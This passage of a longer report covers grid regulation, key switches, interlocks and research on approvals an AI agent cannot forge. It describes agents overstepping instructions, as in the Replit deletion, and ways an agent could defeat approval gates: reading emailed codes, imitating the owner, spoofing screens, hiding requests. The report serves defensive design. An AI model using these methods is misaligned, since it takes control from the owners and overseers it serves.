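The CIP-005 standard covers high- and medium-impact systems. Any such system on a routable network must be inside a defined electronic perimeter, even if that network has no outside connection, and traffic may cross only at controlled access points. A person connecting remotely must go through an intermediate host, encrypt the connection as far as that host, and use multi-factor login (Ferris, *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3*, 2025). The company must also be able to tell when a vendor's session is active and to cut it off. ReliabilityFirst's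 *CIP Supply Chain Cyber Security Requirements in Depth Part 2* (2019) attributes the vendor requirement to the 2015 attack in Ukraine, although this is the writer's belief about FERC's motive. The standard allows a company to put high- and low-impact systems inside one perimeter if it protects them all to the higher level.

It is unclear whether CIP-005 would require a power company to send its own AI agent through an intermediate host or to require a second factor. Alrich (2016), in a blog post on these standards, quotes a warning from FERC that the requirements for interactive access might not apply to a machine-to-machine connection. Such a connection could then reach a control system without credentials, encryption or an intermediate host. NERC later added controls on vendors' machine-to-machine sessions, but a company's own agent is neither a vendor nor a person. The perimeter's access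 points would still restrict the agent's traffic. A company that also wants an intermediate host and a second factor for its agents should probably require them in its own policy.

Most grid control systems are low-impact and come under a lighter standard, CIP-003. Since 1 April 2026, this standard has required security controls on vendors' remote access to them, according to ReliabilityFirst's *The Lighthouse*. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved a further version, which adds requirements to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. FERC is concerned that attackers could strike many small sites at once and cause much more harm than they could by attacking any one site. NERC's *CIP-003-11 Implementation Plan* (2024) gives companies 36 months to comply, partly because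 they will have to hire staff and rearrange networks. The requirements should therefore take effect around the middle of 2029.

Michael Ravnitzky and Tammer Haddad told FERC that the new version of the standard was too weak. Ravnitzky wanted mandatory segmentation or an equivalent, because an intruder at a weakly protected site can use it to reach more important systems. Haddad objected that the standard would require companies to detect intruders but not to respond to them. FERC approved the standard unchanged. It replied that authentication and detection would reduce the risk Ravnitzky described, that companies must already have incident response plans, and that NERC was working on further measures.

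FERC estimated that logins and monitoring would cost a small company about $34,000, including $15,000 for paperwork over three years. That is probably less than a year's pay for one technician, which helps explain why regulators turn to network controls before they consider staffing remote sites. A company that had to redesign its network would presumably pay much more.

The standards are also becoming less tied to a fixed boundary. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) describes eleven revised standards that take effect on 1 April 2028 and accommodate virtualisation, where several software-defined machines share the same hardware. NERC's *CIP-005-8 Technical Rationale* (2024) keeps the perimeter but allows for "zero trust" designs, which check each request by identity and context instead of trusting everything inside the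 perimeter.

Since 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required operators of American nuclear power plants to protect the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency response against cyberattack. Its guidance describes one acceptable design in which data flows only outward from the most protected systems, but the rule does not require data diodes.

None of these rules covers a town waterworks, although water systems were among the main victims of the Unitronics attacks.

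### What remains advice

The NCSC principles and the CISA guide are voluntary. NCSC describes its principles as "goals rather than minimum requirements" and accepts that an organisation may not have the resources to take every step at once. CISA wrote mainly for federal agencies, though it invites anyone with industrial systems to use the guide. CISA warns against applying office security methods wholesale to a plant. Some controllers are decades old and can't support modern logins, and a security measure that interrupts a continuous process can itself be dangerous.

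Neither document recommends local approval for ordinary commands. NCSC comes closest, saying it may be appropriate to let only people with physical access administer critical security controls and obsolete systems. CISA recommends multi-factor authentication for changes to firmware or logic on critical systems, and notes that plants commonly use physical access as the second factor. For example, an engineer might need both a password and a key to the room where the controller is. Both recommendations cover rare changes that can disable other protections, as in the 2026 attacks on controller logic.

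NCSC also recommends that monitoring, analytics and business systems observe the plant but have no direct control over it. The recommendation does not single out AI, but it applies directly to many proposed uses of it. An agent that predicts pump failures would count as analytics, and letting it stop the pumps as well would combine two functions that NCSC wants to keep separate.

### Exposure and the evidence of effect

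Many controllers still have no effective network boundary in front of them. NCSC considers any system visible to internet scanning services, such as the exposed Siemens controllers in the NSA advisory, highly likely to become a target. The advisory doesn't give the number of those controllers. CISA's earlier count of compromised Unitronics devices is only a minimum for the number of exposed devices of that brand, because it omits those the attackers missed or ignored.

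Owners may not know how exposed their systems are. The NSA and its partners say this is a particular risk where a contractor has set up remote access to the controllers. NCSC adds that internet addresses can change, especially for cloud services, and that an unsecured radio link may be missing from the network diagram. Surveys that ask companies whether they have segmented their networks probably have the same weakness, because managers can describe only the connections they know about.

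The incident record is good evidence that exposure is dangerous. A basic boundary would have blocked the direct connections used in the Unitronics attacks and the 2026 campaign. The record is weaker evidence of how well segmentation stops a capable intruder who is already in the office network, because failed attacks seldom become public. CISA calls segmentation foundational but not foolproof. People can connect an isolated network to other networks, misconfigure segments or write access rules that are too generous. CISA also says that monitors inside a plant's network typically miss abuse of remote access until the intruder begins sending malicious commands.

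AI may make these boundaries harder to defend. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that models tested by the consultancy Booz Allen worked through unfamiliar industrial networks and moved physical equipment.

An owner can test the most important claim about a segmented network, but has no comparable test for whether an operator will refuse a bad request months from now. If the office network is supposed to have no path to the dosing controllers, a tester can try to connect to them. A diode passes this test as long as the hardware stays in place and no other link bypasses it. A firewall passes until someone changes a rule, which is why ReliabilityFirst recommends periodically checking that each rule still has a business need and examining the traffic that actually enters and leaves.

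### An agent outside the boundary

The safest place for an agent is outside the plant's boundary, with a copy of the plant's data. It might read the second historian in the DMZ, notice that a pump is drawing more current than usual and write a report for the maintenance team. If the data comes through a diode, the agent can't send a command back through that link. The diode blocks a wrong command regardless of which of the four sources described earlier caused it.

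The agent can still affect the plant through people. If it wrongly recommends a higher chlorine dose in a report and an operator enters the figure without checking it, the plant receives a wrong command from an authorised person. The agent may also have other tools, such as email, for contacting plant staff or contractors.

If a firewall rather than a diode protects the plant, the agent's isolation depends on the firewall's rules and on which credentials the agent can find. An agent on the office network that finds an engineer's saved password might be able to use the engineer's route into the plant. Multi-factor login helps only if the agent can't also obtain the second factor. Companies sometimes store the secret that generates one-time codes alongside the password so that automated jobs can log in, which means software can read both factors.

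### An agent inside that proposes changes

Some tasks need fresher or more detailed data than an exported copy provides. For these, an owner might put an agent inside the plant's network, let it read the controllers and have it place proposed set points in a queue. An operator then enters the ones they accept. Formally, this agent has no more authority than one outside the network, but the network may not enforce that limit.

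Since most industrial networks lack authentication, a controller may accept a write command from any machine that can reach it. An agent on the same network segment could then change a set point directly, even if its instructions allow it only to propose changes. The Replit case showed that such an instruction offers little protection when the agent's access permits more. To enforce the limit, the owner would have to put the agent in its own zone, with a conduit that carries read requests to the controllers and blocks writes. The proposal queue would be on a separate machine that passes nothing to a controller automatically.

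Many agents send text to a model in a provider's data centre and act on the reply. Inside the plant, such an agent needs a two-way internet connection, which an outward-only diode makes impossible. The owner would have to run a model on site or open a path through the DMZ to let the provider's replies into the plant. Anyone who could tamper with those replies could influence the agent. CISA describes a similar problem with security software that depends on its vendor's cloud servers, and recommends a staging server in the DMZ so that machines inside the plant don't communicate with the vendor directly. This works for software updates, which can wait, but an agent would still need a reply at every step.

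### An agent inside that can write

An agent with permission to change set points can respond within seconds, even at night or at sites with no staff. Segmentation can still restrict its actions. The owner can let it write to the chlorine set point but not to the shutdown system, limit the values that the conduit accepts, and close the session outside certain hours. These limits apply whatever the agent's reasons are. They are also simple enough for an engineer to check, unlike the model.

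Within those limits, however, every command goes through. Segmentation restricts who can send commands, but a permitted sender can still make a mistake, as the employee at Oldsmar did if the city manager's account is right.

The engineer's chlorine command shows what network boundaries can miss. The first firewall checks which machine is connecting and where to. The intermediate host checks a password and a second factor, and perhaps the time of day. The conduit into the dosing zone may check that the message changes a set point and that the new value is within range. Suppose heavy rain has washed extra organic matter into the reservoir, so the water uses up chlorine faster. An agent working from yesterday's readings lowers the dose to a value that would normally be fine. The command comes from the right machine, with valid credentials, during permitted hours and within the permitted range,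 so it will pass every boundary and leave the water underdosed. To stop it, a person or a device at the works would have to compare the command with a current measurement of the water.

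## Key switches and automatic interlocks

Many plants have two kinds of device that can stop a bad command after it has passed every network boundary. A mode switch on the front of a controller blocks certain changes until someone walks up and turns it. An interlock automatically keeps the process within safe limits. The switch is an old form of physical and local authorization, so its record shows how well such a rule works when busy people must follow it every day.

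### What each switch position blocks

Controllers made by Rockwell Automation, the first brand named in the 2026 campaign, have a switch with three positions: run, remote and program. In the run position, the controller executes its stored logic and drives the equipment. According to Rockwell's *Controller Operation Modes*, a controller in this position will not accept a new project file, edits to the current one or a mode change from the programming software. Rockwell's *Change the Operation Mode* adds that the run position also blocks updates to the firmware, the built-in software that operates the controller.

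In the program position, the controller stops executing its logic and accepts a new project. Its outputs go to a state that engineers chose in advance, which might leave a pump off or a valve open. Rockwell warns that this can be dangerous and that nobody should use the position as an emergency stop.

The remote position lets the programming software choose the mode. An engineer can edit the logic over the network while the equipment is running. To load a complete new project, the engineer must first switch the controller to remote program mode, which can also be done through the software. An intruder or an AI agent with the same software and access could do the same, so the remote position offers little protection against new logic.

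*SoK* (2024), a survey of controller security, explains that the position of a controller's physical key takes precedence over any mode requested through the programming software.

The same key position label can mean different things on different brands. The Tricon, a controller for emergency shutdown systems, also has run, remote and program positions, plus a stop position that halts its program. Its maker, Invensys, described these positions for American nuclear regulators in *Tricon V10 Conformance to Regulatory Guide 1.152* (2010). The Tricon's remote position blocks new logic.

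| Controller and position | New logic over the network | New values, such as set points, over the network |
|---|---|---|
| Rockwell, run | Refused | Apparently accepted, if engineers made the value writable |
| Rockwell, remote | Accepted, in some cases after a mode change from software | Accepted, if writable |
| Rockwell, program | Accepted | The logic that would use them is not running |
| Tricon, run | Refused | Refused, unless the stored program opens a time window for them |
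| Tricon, remote | Refused | Accepted, if writable |
| Tricon, program | Accepted | Accepted |

A company whose policy is only to keep controllers out of program mode would therefore protect the logic in its Tricons but not in its Rockwell controllers.

### Why a bad set point can still get through

Rockwell controllers store a set point as a tag, a named value in memory. Rockwell Automation's *About external access to public and private data* explains that engineers give each tag one of three settings: read/write, read only or none. Operator screens and other companies' software can change any tag set to read/write. Rockwell's list of operations that the key switch's run position blocks does not include writing to a tag, and its *Requirements for Use Control* describes tag access as a separate setting from the switch.

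This implies that the controller still accepts ordinary set-point changes in the run position. Most owners would want that, because otherwise an operator would have to visit the controller for every small change in the chlorine dose. But it means such a switch would not have blocked the change to the lye setting at Oldsmar, whoever entered it.

The switch can still protect a limit on the set point. If the stored logic rejects any chlorine dose above 4 milligrams per litre, an agent with write access could raise the dose from 2 to 3. To reach 20, it would first have to change the logic, as the attackers of 2026 did, and the controller would block that change while the switch is in the run position.

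Rockwell warns that the run position also does not prevent changes to the controller's security policy, which sets who may connect and what they may do. Changing that policy could disrupt a running plant.

### What US agencies advise

CISA's *Iranian Cyber Actors May Target Vulnerable US Networks and Entities of Interest* (June 2025), issued with three other agencies, recommended keeping PLCs in run mode rather than program mode. It listed this with interlocks, safety systems and redundant sensors as ways to reduce the damage from an intrusion.

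The advice became more specific after attackers began changing controller logic in American plants. In April 2026, the FBI and its partners told owners of Rockwell devices to put the physical switch in the run position. They told owners of any controller with such a switch to use the program or remote position only during an update, then switch back immediately. In July, the FBI added that owners should check the project file before switching to run, because that position locks in the controller's existing logic, including any an attacker has left there.

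For controllers that change mode only through software, the agencies recommend turning on programming protection in the configuration software. This restricts who can change the logic, but it is not physical authorization, because an agent or intruder with the right credentials could still change it.

All of this depends on someone turning the switch back after every update. At a Saudi refinery in 2017, nobody did.

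### The Triton attack

Petro Rabigh is a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Its emergency shutdown system used Schneider Electric's Tricon controllers, which shut down part of the plant when they detect dangerous conditions. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), attackers entered the company's office network by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall. From there they reached an engineering workstation that could program the safety controllers.

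In June, one safety controller tripped and stopped refinery operations for a week. Julian Gutmanis, who later helped investigate the attack, said that Schneider had blamed the June failure on a mechanical fault. Schneider replied in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) that the plant had removed the processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory. Removing them had cut their power and cleared the memory that might have revealed an attack. The intruders kept their access for another two months.

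Six safety controllers tripped at 7.43 p.m. on Friday 4 August. E&E News reports that engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. The controllers shut the process down because a check comparing the program code on their redundant processors had failed. Idaho National Laboratory puts the plant's losses at ten days of production and about $938,000 in revenue. The attackers probably did not intend the shutdown. Gutmanis described the worst case as a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide, which the compromised controllers might have failed to prevent.

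The key switches on the six controllers were in the program position, and E&E News reports that the attackers could overwrite only controllers in that position. The manufacturer's instructions were to leave the key in run, remove it and store it securely. Idaho National Laboratory says at one point that the attackers put a key in the program position, but the attackers were working over the network and could not have turned it. Other accounts say staff had left the keys in that position. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* adds that the controller cabinets were unlocked.

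The podcaster Rhysider, who interviewed Gutmanis and another investigator, suggests that staff left the key turned because they were too lazy to make a second trip to the controllers. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because the controllers were ten minutes' walk from the control room. To load a change, a technician had to walk out and turn the key, return to the control room to send the change, then walk out again to turn the key back. With the final return, that is 40 minutes of walking.

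Operators received alarms about the key position. Plant procedure required them to acknowledge these alarms only once a day, so they cleared them and carried on. The hazard was real, but after enough uneventful days operators treated the alarm as routine.

Petro Rabigh was probably not unusual. The trade magazine Efficient Plant reports that keys are routinely left in program or remote for the convenience of maintenance staff. A technician who leaves the key in program saves time that day, and doing so causes harm only if someone attacks the plant, which might never happen.

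After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended that operator screens show an alarm whenever a Tricon is in program mode, and that staff remove and secure the key. The industrial security company Dragos also argues for alarms in *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, but warns that operators will disregard them if they get too many. Since Petro Rabigh already had the alarm, securing the key seems the more useful advice. A supervisor can require technicians to return the key before closing a maintenance job. A switch that returned to run mode by itself after an hour would be better still, because nobody would have to remember to turn it back.

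Dragos says the attack would have failed if the switches had been in the run position. Turning them to run afterwards would not have been enough. Three processors in a Tricon read the key's position and take a majority vote, and the controller's software then enforces the result; the key does not physically break a circuit. Once the attackers had altered that software, they could send commands to the controller whatever the key's position.

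The check that did stop the plant worked without any action from the operators, who had not noticed a problem. This was partly luck, because a fault in the attackers' software triggered the check. Without that fault, the software might have stayed in place until the plant needed an emergency shutdown.

### Limits that apply to every command

Some interlocks are purely mechanical. In a common type of relief valve, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes the spring's force, and then the valve opens and releases the contents. The valve has no network connection or password, and it opens whether the excess pressure came from an operator's mistake, an agent's command or a blocked pipe.

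Other interlocks are electrical. An engineer can wire a float switch in a tank directly into the power supply of the pump that fills the tank. When the water reaches the float, the pump loses power, even if the PLC is still commanding it to run.

The size of the equipment can also act as a limit. For example, a waterworks that treats 10 million litres a day and aims for 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre needs 20 kilograms of chlorine a day. If its dosing pump can deliver at most 40 kilograms a day, no set point can raise the average dose above 4 milligrams per litre, the US limit for drinking water. If an agent entered 11,100, the pump would just run at full speed.

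This calculation assumes a steady flow of water. If the flow drops to a quarter at night and the pump keeps running at full speed, the dose rises to 16 milligrams per litre. The engineer would need a second interlock that slows or stops the pump when the flow falls. A small pump is also a poor fit for a plant like Oldsmar's, where the source water varies.

Limits are harder to design when doing too little is also dangerous. A cap on the chlorine dose would not have stopped the agent in the earlier example, which lowered the dose after heavy rain. An analyser at the outlet could measure the remaining chlorine and close a valve if there was too little, but this would cut off the town's water, including at hospitals and fire hydrants. Interlocks work best when the process has a safe state to fall back on. Stopping is usually safe for a refinery unit, but not for a water supply that a town can't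 go without for long.

Large plants often add a safety instrumented system like Petro Rabigh's, with its own sensors, controllers and valves. It can combine many readings, which a spring can't do, and it acts without anyone's permission. But someone can reprogram it. Mostia (2018), in *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, criticised Petro Rabigh for using the same engineering terminals for its ordinary controls and its safety system. An intruder who took over one of those terminals could reach both systems.

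A plant that wants to use an agent should check what each interlock depends on. A limit programmed into the same PLC that the agent adjusts is only as safe as that PLC's logic. A limit in a separate safety controller is safe if the agent has no path to the controller and its key switch is in the run position. A relief valve is a mechanical device that a person would have to remove by hand.

### What happened when software replaced hardware interlocks

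The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three of them died as a result. The machine could aim a weak electron beam at the patient's body, or it could fire a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. The main danger was that it would fire the strong beam without the target in place.

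An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check that the parts were in the right place.

In 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed a correction made during that time. The machine moved the target out of the way for an electron treatment but kept the beam at X-ray strength. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the operator did not understand, and a single keystroke let her continue. The same thing happened to another patient at the clinic less than a month later, and both men died.

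Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the best-known investigation of the accidents in 1993, found that the Therac-20's software had the same error. There it had blown fuses but injured no one, because the hardware blocked the beam. This is unusually good evidence for interlocks, since the same fault occurred in two similar machines, one with hardware protection and one with little of it. After the accidents, the manufacturer added a hardware circuit to the Therac-25 that could shut off the beam independently of the computer.

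Interlocks can also hide faults, as the Therac-20 shows. Because the hardware kept catching the error, nobody had a strong reason to look for it, and the software seemed more reliable than it was. Likewise, if an undersized pump keeps an agent's bad set points from doing harm for a year, the owner may conclude that the agent is trustworthy and install a bigger pump. Logging every time a limit takes effect would reveal the problem.

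### How the two protections compare

A mode switch lets ordinary commands through without delay, but changes to logic must wait until someone reaches the controller, which took ten minutes at Petro Rabigh and could take hours at a remote pumping station. An interlock doesn't delay any command that keeps the process within its limits, but it can stop the process unnecessarily, for example when a sensor fails, and restarting a large plant can take days.

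A key switch set to run blocks every change to the controller's logic over the network, including kinds of sabotage that no engineer thought of. Once someone turns it to program for a legitimate update, it permits any other change too until they turn it back. An agent that persuaded a technician to turn the key for a small correction could therefore load something quite different. An interlock that is separate from the controller keeps working during the update, but it covers only hazards that its designers foresaw and found a way to measure.

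Changing an interlock is slow and expensive. The plant has to buy, install and test a bigger dosing pump, for example, and a new trip limit in a safety system normally needs an engineering review. This is inconvenient when the plant's needs change, but it also prevents an agent from persuading someone to change the limit in an afternoon. A key switch is cheaper because many controllers already have one, and using it mainly takes a technician's time.

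Both protections can fail through neglect. A switch fails when someone forgets to turn it back. An interlock more often fails because someone bypasses it, perhaps to test a sensor or stop repeated false trips, and then leaves the bypass on. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* points out that a bypass reduces the plant's protection and increases its operating risk. Relief valves can also corrode or stick if nobody tests them. The switch is the more fragile protection because a key can be left in program mode by simple forgetfulness, while defeating an interlock usually takes a deliberate act that a plant can require staff to record.

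Interlocks are also better suited to set points that an agent might adjust hundreds of times a day.

### Equivalents for agents that handle data and money

The owner of an agent that manages databases or payments can set limits similar to those on a physical valve or pump. Such a limit is out of the agent's reach only if a separate system enforces it and the agent neither holds nor could obtain a credential that can change it. A rule in the agent's instructions fails this test, as the Replit deletion showed. A spending cap in the harness also fails if the agent can edit files on the computer where the harness runs.

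*Deletion delays* keep data for a set time after a command to delete it. They often protect against mistakes but not against a determined agent, because the account that deletes a file can also empty the recycle bin. Some services enforce a minimum delay. Amazon's cloud service, for example, waits at least seven days before it destroys an encryption key, and even the account's owner cannot shorten that minimum. Nobody can use the key during the wait, so any program that depends on it may stop working. This causes some harm, but it also tends to alert someone while the deletion can still be cancelled.

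A delay is useful only if somebody notices the action in time. If an agent deletes an archive that the company opens once a year, a seven-day delay will probably end before anyone notices.

*Storage that cannot be overwritten* keeps each saved copy unchanged until a fixed date. Amazon's version has two modes. In governance mode, an account with a special permission can remove the lock early. In compliance mode, no user, including the account's most powerful one, can delete the locked copy or shorten its retention period. Only compliance mode protects the copy from an agent with administrator credentials, and closing the whole account would still destroy the data. The owner has to make sure the agent can't close the account, or hold another copy elsewhere.

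This protection is inflexible. A company that locks the wrong files for seven years has to pay to store them for that long, and may be unable to erase personal data when a customer asks. An agent could also still delete the live database, leaving customers without service until staff restored it from the locked backup. Like any backup, a locked one covers only what someone remembered to include.

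*Spending limits enforced by a bank* automatically block any payment over the limit, whatever the agent's reason for making it. But many banks let customers raise their limits online, so an agent that can log in as the customer may be able to raise its own. The owner should give the agent a separate login that can make payments but not change settings. The limit should also cover the total for a day or month, because a cap of $1,000 per payment would not stop 500 payments of $900.

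A prepaid card is simpler and safer. If the owner loads $500 onto a card with no overdraft or link to another account, the agent can't spend more than $500. The card works like the undersized dosing pump and has the same weakness, because the agent can't pay an urgent $600 bill. The protection disappears if the card tops itself up automatically.

By default, the cloud budget tools that Amazon and Google offer only send a warning when spending passes a chosen amount. They don't stop the spending, though users could easily assume they do. An agent that starts thousands of machines on a Friday night could run up charges all weekend while the warnings go unread.

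## When an approval channel is out of the agent's reach

A fixed limit such as a $500 prepaid card also blocks a legitimate $600 bill, so owners usually want some way to lift it. The limit then protects them only if the agent can't lift it too. Circle, a digital-currency company, offers wallets from which an AI agent can spend up to a daily cap. According to *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), changing the cap requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the account's owner. The request goes through the wallet's software and the code arrives by email, so the approval is out of band only if the agent can't read the owner's inbox. People often let their agents read their email, and an agent with that access can find the code and enter it.

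Circle's *Quickstart* warns customers never to give an agent unrestricted access to that email account. NIST doesn't count email as out-of-band. It allows codes sent over the telephone network but restricts their use, and it advises services to consider warning signs, such as a recent SIM card change, before sending a code.

### What makes an approval independent

An approval adds protection only if someone who has taken over the agent still can't produce it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, take this test from two-factor logins. If a user types a password and a one-time code into the same fake website, the thief gets both with one trick, so the two factors aren't independent. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that independence depends on where an approval is produced and who can operate the process, whatever technology it uses. A passkey, a cryptographic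 login key that replaces a password, gives no independence if it is on the agent's own computer. Neither does a code-generating app if the agent can read the secret the app uses to calculate its codes.

To apply the test, an owner has to list everything the agent can reach, including its tools and their output, the computer it runs on, the credentials stored there, and the chat with its owner. The chat is easy to overlook. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

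The owner could keep the agent out of the inbox, as Circle advises. Breckenridge and colleagues consider this sensible but fragile, because the owner has to foresee every other route to the same email, such as a browser that is already logged in. Agents built on many of the ten AI models they tested got past approval gates they could reach. They therefore looked for an approval method that stays secure whatever tools the agent has.

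### A model of the problem

They call such an approval *inalienable human-in-the-loop*, or I-HITL, meaning that the agent cannot take the human's decision away. Their model starts with a human, a *platform* (the computer on which the agent runs, such as the owner's laptop) and a *service* (whatever carries out the action, such as a bank). The human can look at the laptop's screen and type on its keyboard but cannot contact the bank directly, so every message between them passes through the laptop.

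In the model, the agent controls the laptop completely and can read, change, invent or discard any message there. This assumption is pessimistic, since many agents run with limited permissions. Breckenridge and colleagues defend it by arguing that companies are building agents into more and more kinds of computer, and that agents have escaped from their restricted environments before. The bank in the model is honest. It decides which actions need approval and executes exactly the action that the human approved.

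An I-HITL protocol has an enrolment step, an approval step and a check. At enrolment, the bank obtains a verification key, a value that lets it test later approvals. During approval, it receives a proof for one particular action, which it then checks against the key. The protocol has to satisfy two requirements:

- *Completeness*: if everyone follows the procedure, nobody interferes and the human says yes, the bank accepts the proof.
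- *Approval-binding*: if the bank accepts a proof for an action, the human must have received a request for that same action and approved it. This has to hold whatever the agent does, including during enrolment.

Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. A bank that rejects every payment satisfies approval-binding, and a bank that accepts every payment satisfies completeness.

Neither requirement guarantees that a request gets through, because the agent can still discard or delay messages. For example, an agent that wanted to avoid a security update might hide the request to approve it. Breckenridge and colleagues' protocol can stop an agent from acting without permission, but they leave selective blocking of messages to whoever designs the application.

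### Why approval through the agent's own computer fails

If every message passes through the agent's computer, no protocol can satisfy both requirements. Breckenridge and colleagues prove this by having the agent imitate the human.

Suppose a bank uses a procedure that satisfies completeness and runs entirely through the owner's laptop. The agent writes a program that follows the same steps the owner would. When the bank asks for approval of a $5,000 transfer, the agent sends the request to this program instead of the screen and has the program answer yes. The bank then receives exactly the messages it would receive from an owner who agreed. Completeness requires the bank to accept those messages, but the owner never saw the request, so the procedure violates approval-binding.

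A more elaborate procedure doesn't help. If the bank adds a longer code or a second confirmation screen, the imitation receives that too and responds as the instructions require. The proof holds even if the human can do cryptography in their head.

The proof assumes that nobody starts with a shared secret, so it doesn't cover a password that the owner and the bank agreed on in advance. But once the owner types that password into the laptop, the agent has it too. A printed sheet of single-use codes would last longer, but an agent that receives a fresh code could discard the owner's payment and use the code for a different one, unless the bank had tied the code to the original payment.

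The argument adapts an earlier result about online banking and internet voting. In *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015) worked out when a person can communicate securely with a server through a compromised computer. They found that this generally requires a trusted device, and they count a printed code sheet as one. In their model the device can share keys with the server from the start. Breckenridge and colleagues drop that assumption, so they also have to explain how the service comes to trust the device.

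### What a trusted device has to provide

A *trusted entity* is anything honest that the agent does not control. It could be a separate device that the person carries, secure hardware inside the agent's own computer, or a place such as a bank branch. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, a second device added no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own machine.

The device also has to be connected to the human and the service in the right way. A channel is *authentic* if the agent can't alter messages on it or insert its own, although it may be able to read them. A channel is *confidential* if the agent can't read the messages, although it may be able to insert some. A *secure* channel is both. The main theorem of Breckenridge and colleagues states that an I-HITL protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

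- the channel from the device to the human is confidential, or the channel from the human to the device is authentic; and
- the channel from the service to the device is confidential, or the channel from the device to the service is authentic.

The approval device must be able to show the person something the agent can't read, or receive something from the person that the agent can't forge. The same must be true between the device and the service. If either link lacks both protections, the agent can imitate the party at the other end.

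The proof that these conditions are enough is a set of working procedures. For example, if the device has a keypad that the agent can't operate, the owner types "pay Acme $600" on it. The device signs exactly those words with a secret key, and the laptop passes the signature to the bank. The agent can discard the signature, but if it changes the amount, the signature no longer matches.

If the device instead has a screen that the agent can't read, it displays the payment with a fresh random code. The owner types both into the laptop, and the device signs only if the payment and code match its own record. The agent learns the code when the owner types it, but the code works only for that payment. The wallet's emailed code fails because the agent can read it before the owner has decided whether to approve the payment.

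The link between the device and the bank matters most at enrolment. If the bank can't tell where a verification key came from, the agent can create a key and register it as the owner's device. The bank would then accept approvals from software on the laptop, however secure the owner's real device is.

### From channels to real devices

A bank can't directly observe whether a channel is authentic or confidential, so Breckenridge and colleagues work out what the bank can verify from a device's key, display and input.

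The service needs evidence that the signing key is inside the device. Some manufacturers provide this through *attestation*, a signed statement that a genuine device generated the key. The attestation can also include whether the key can be exported. Many cryptocurrency wallets let owners copy their keys as a backup, and an owner could give that copy to the agent.

The approver should use a trusted display, meaning one where the agent can't alter or imitate what the approver sees. A hardware wallet's own screen qualifies, but a browser tab on the agent's computer doesn't, and neither does a text message, because senders are easy to fake. A trusted display isn't necessarily private. A phone's approval screen may be impossible to alter but still readable by another app, because accessibility tools for disabled users can read other apps' windows.

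An agent's tools can tap buttons and enter text, so a tap on a phone's touchscreen doesn't prove that a person made it. A fingerprint read by a sensor connected directly to secure hardware is better evidence, as is a button press on a hardware wallet. A button only lets the person say yes, so they have to rely on a display to know what they are agreeing to. A keypad that software can't operate lets them enter the action itself.

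The classification also depends on how the human behaves. A device provides *weak* I-HITL if it meets the theorem's conditions when the human is honest and uses it as intended, and *strong* I-HITL if it still meets them when the human tries to give the agent the power of approval.

| Approval method | Trusted display? | Input that software can't fake? | Key that the service can rely on? | I-HITL |
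|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message or email code | No | No | No | Neither form |
| Code-generating authenticator app | No | No | No | Neither form |
| Push-approval app | Yes | Yes, if it requires a biometric | No, the service can't verify its origin | Neither form |
| FIDO2 security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Neither form |
| Bank card reader | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the customer lets the agent use the card | Weak |
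| Wultra Talisman, a security key with a screen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Countersign app on Android | Yes, if the operating system is intact | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Countersign app on iPhone | Yes, if the operating system is intact | Yes, if the operating system is intact | Yes | Strong, if the operating system is intact |

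Code-generating apps such as Google Authenticator meet none of the requirements for an approval channel. During setup, the service normally displays the app's secret as a barcode on the computer, so an agent running on that computer can read the secret and calculate the codes itself. The app also never shows which action a code will approve.

Push-approval apps come much closer. Breckenridge and colleagues assessed Duo Mobile in its strongest configuration, which displays the action and requires a biometric check such as a fingerprint. It still fails because the computer displays an activation code during enrolment, and an agent that reads this code can register its own key. The service also receives only Duo's report that the user approved, with no proof that it can check or show to anyone else.

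This verdict is strict, and Breckenridge and colleagues accept that a company could get strong protection on Android if it trusted Duo to check each phone's key and report honestly. A company already using such an app would still be much better off than one using emailed codes, provided it enrolled its staff's phones before any agent could reach their computers.

The bank card reader is an older handheld device with a keypad and screen but no connection to anything. The customer inserts a bank card, enters a PIN and the payment details, and copies the resulting code into the computer. The card's key has no attestation, but the bank knows where the key is because it put the key on the card and delivered the card to the customer. Only the issuing bank can use this method.

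### What a touch proves

A FIDO2 security key, such as a standard YubiKey, provides neither form of I-HITL because it has no screen, even though it has secure hardware, an attested key and a touch sensor that software can't trigger. This finding matters most for physical authorization, because the approval products mentioned earlier rely on security keys.

To request approval, a service sends the key a *challenge*, a short piece of data that the key signs after the user touches its sensor. The service can calculate the challenge from the details of an action, so that the signature covers those details. But the user sees only what the computer displays. An agent that controls the computer could display "Touch your key to open the payroll report" while the key receives a challenge for a $50,000 transfer. If the user touched the key, the service would receive a valid signature for a transfer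 the user had not agreed to.

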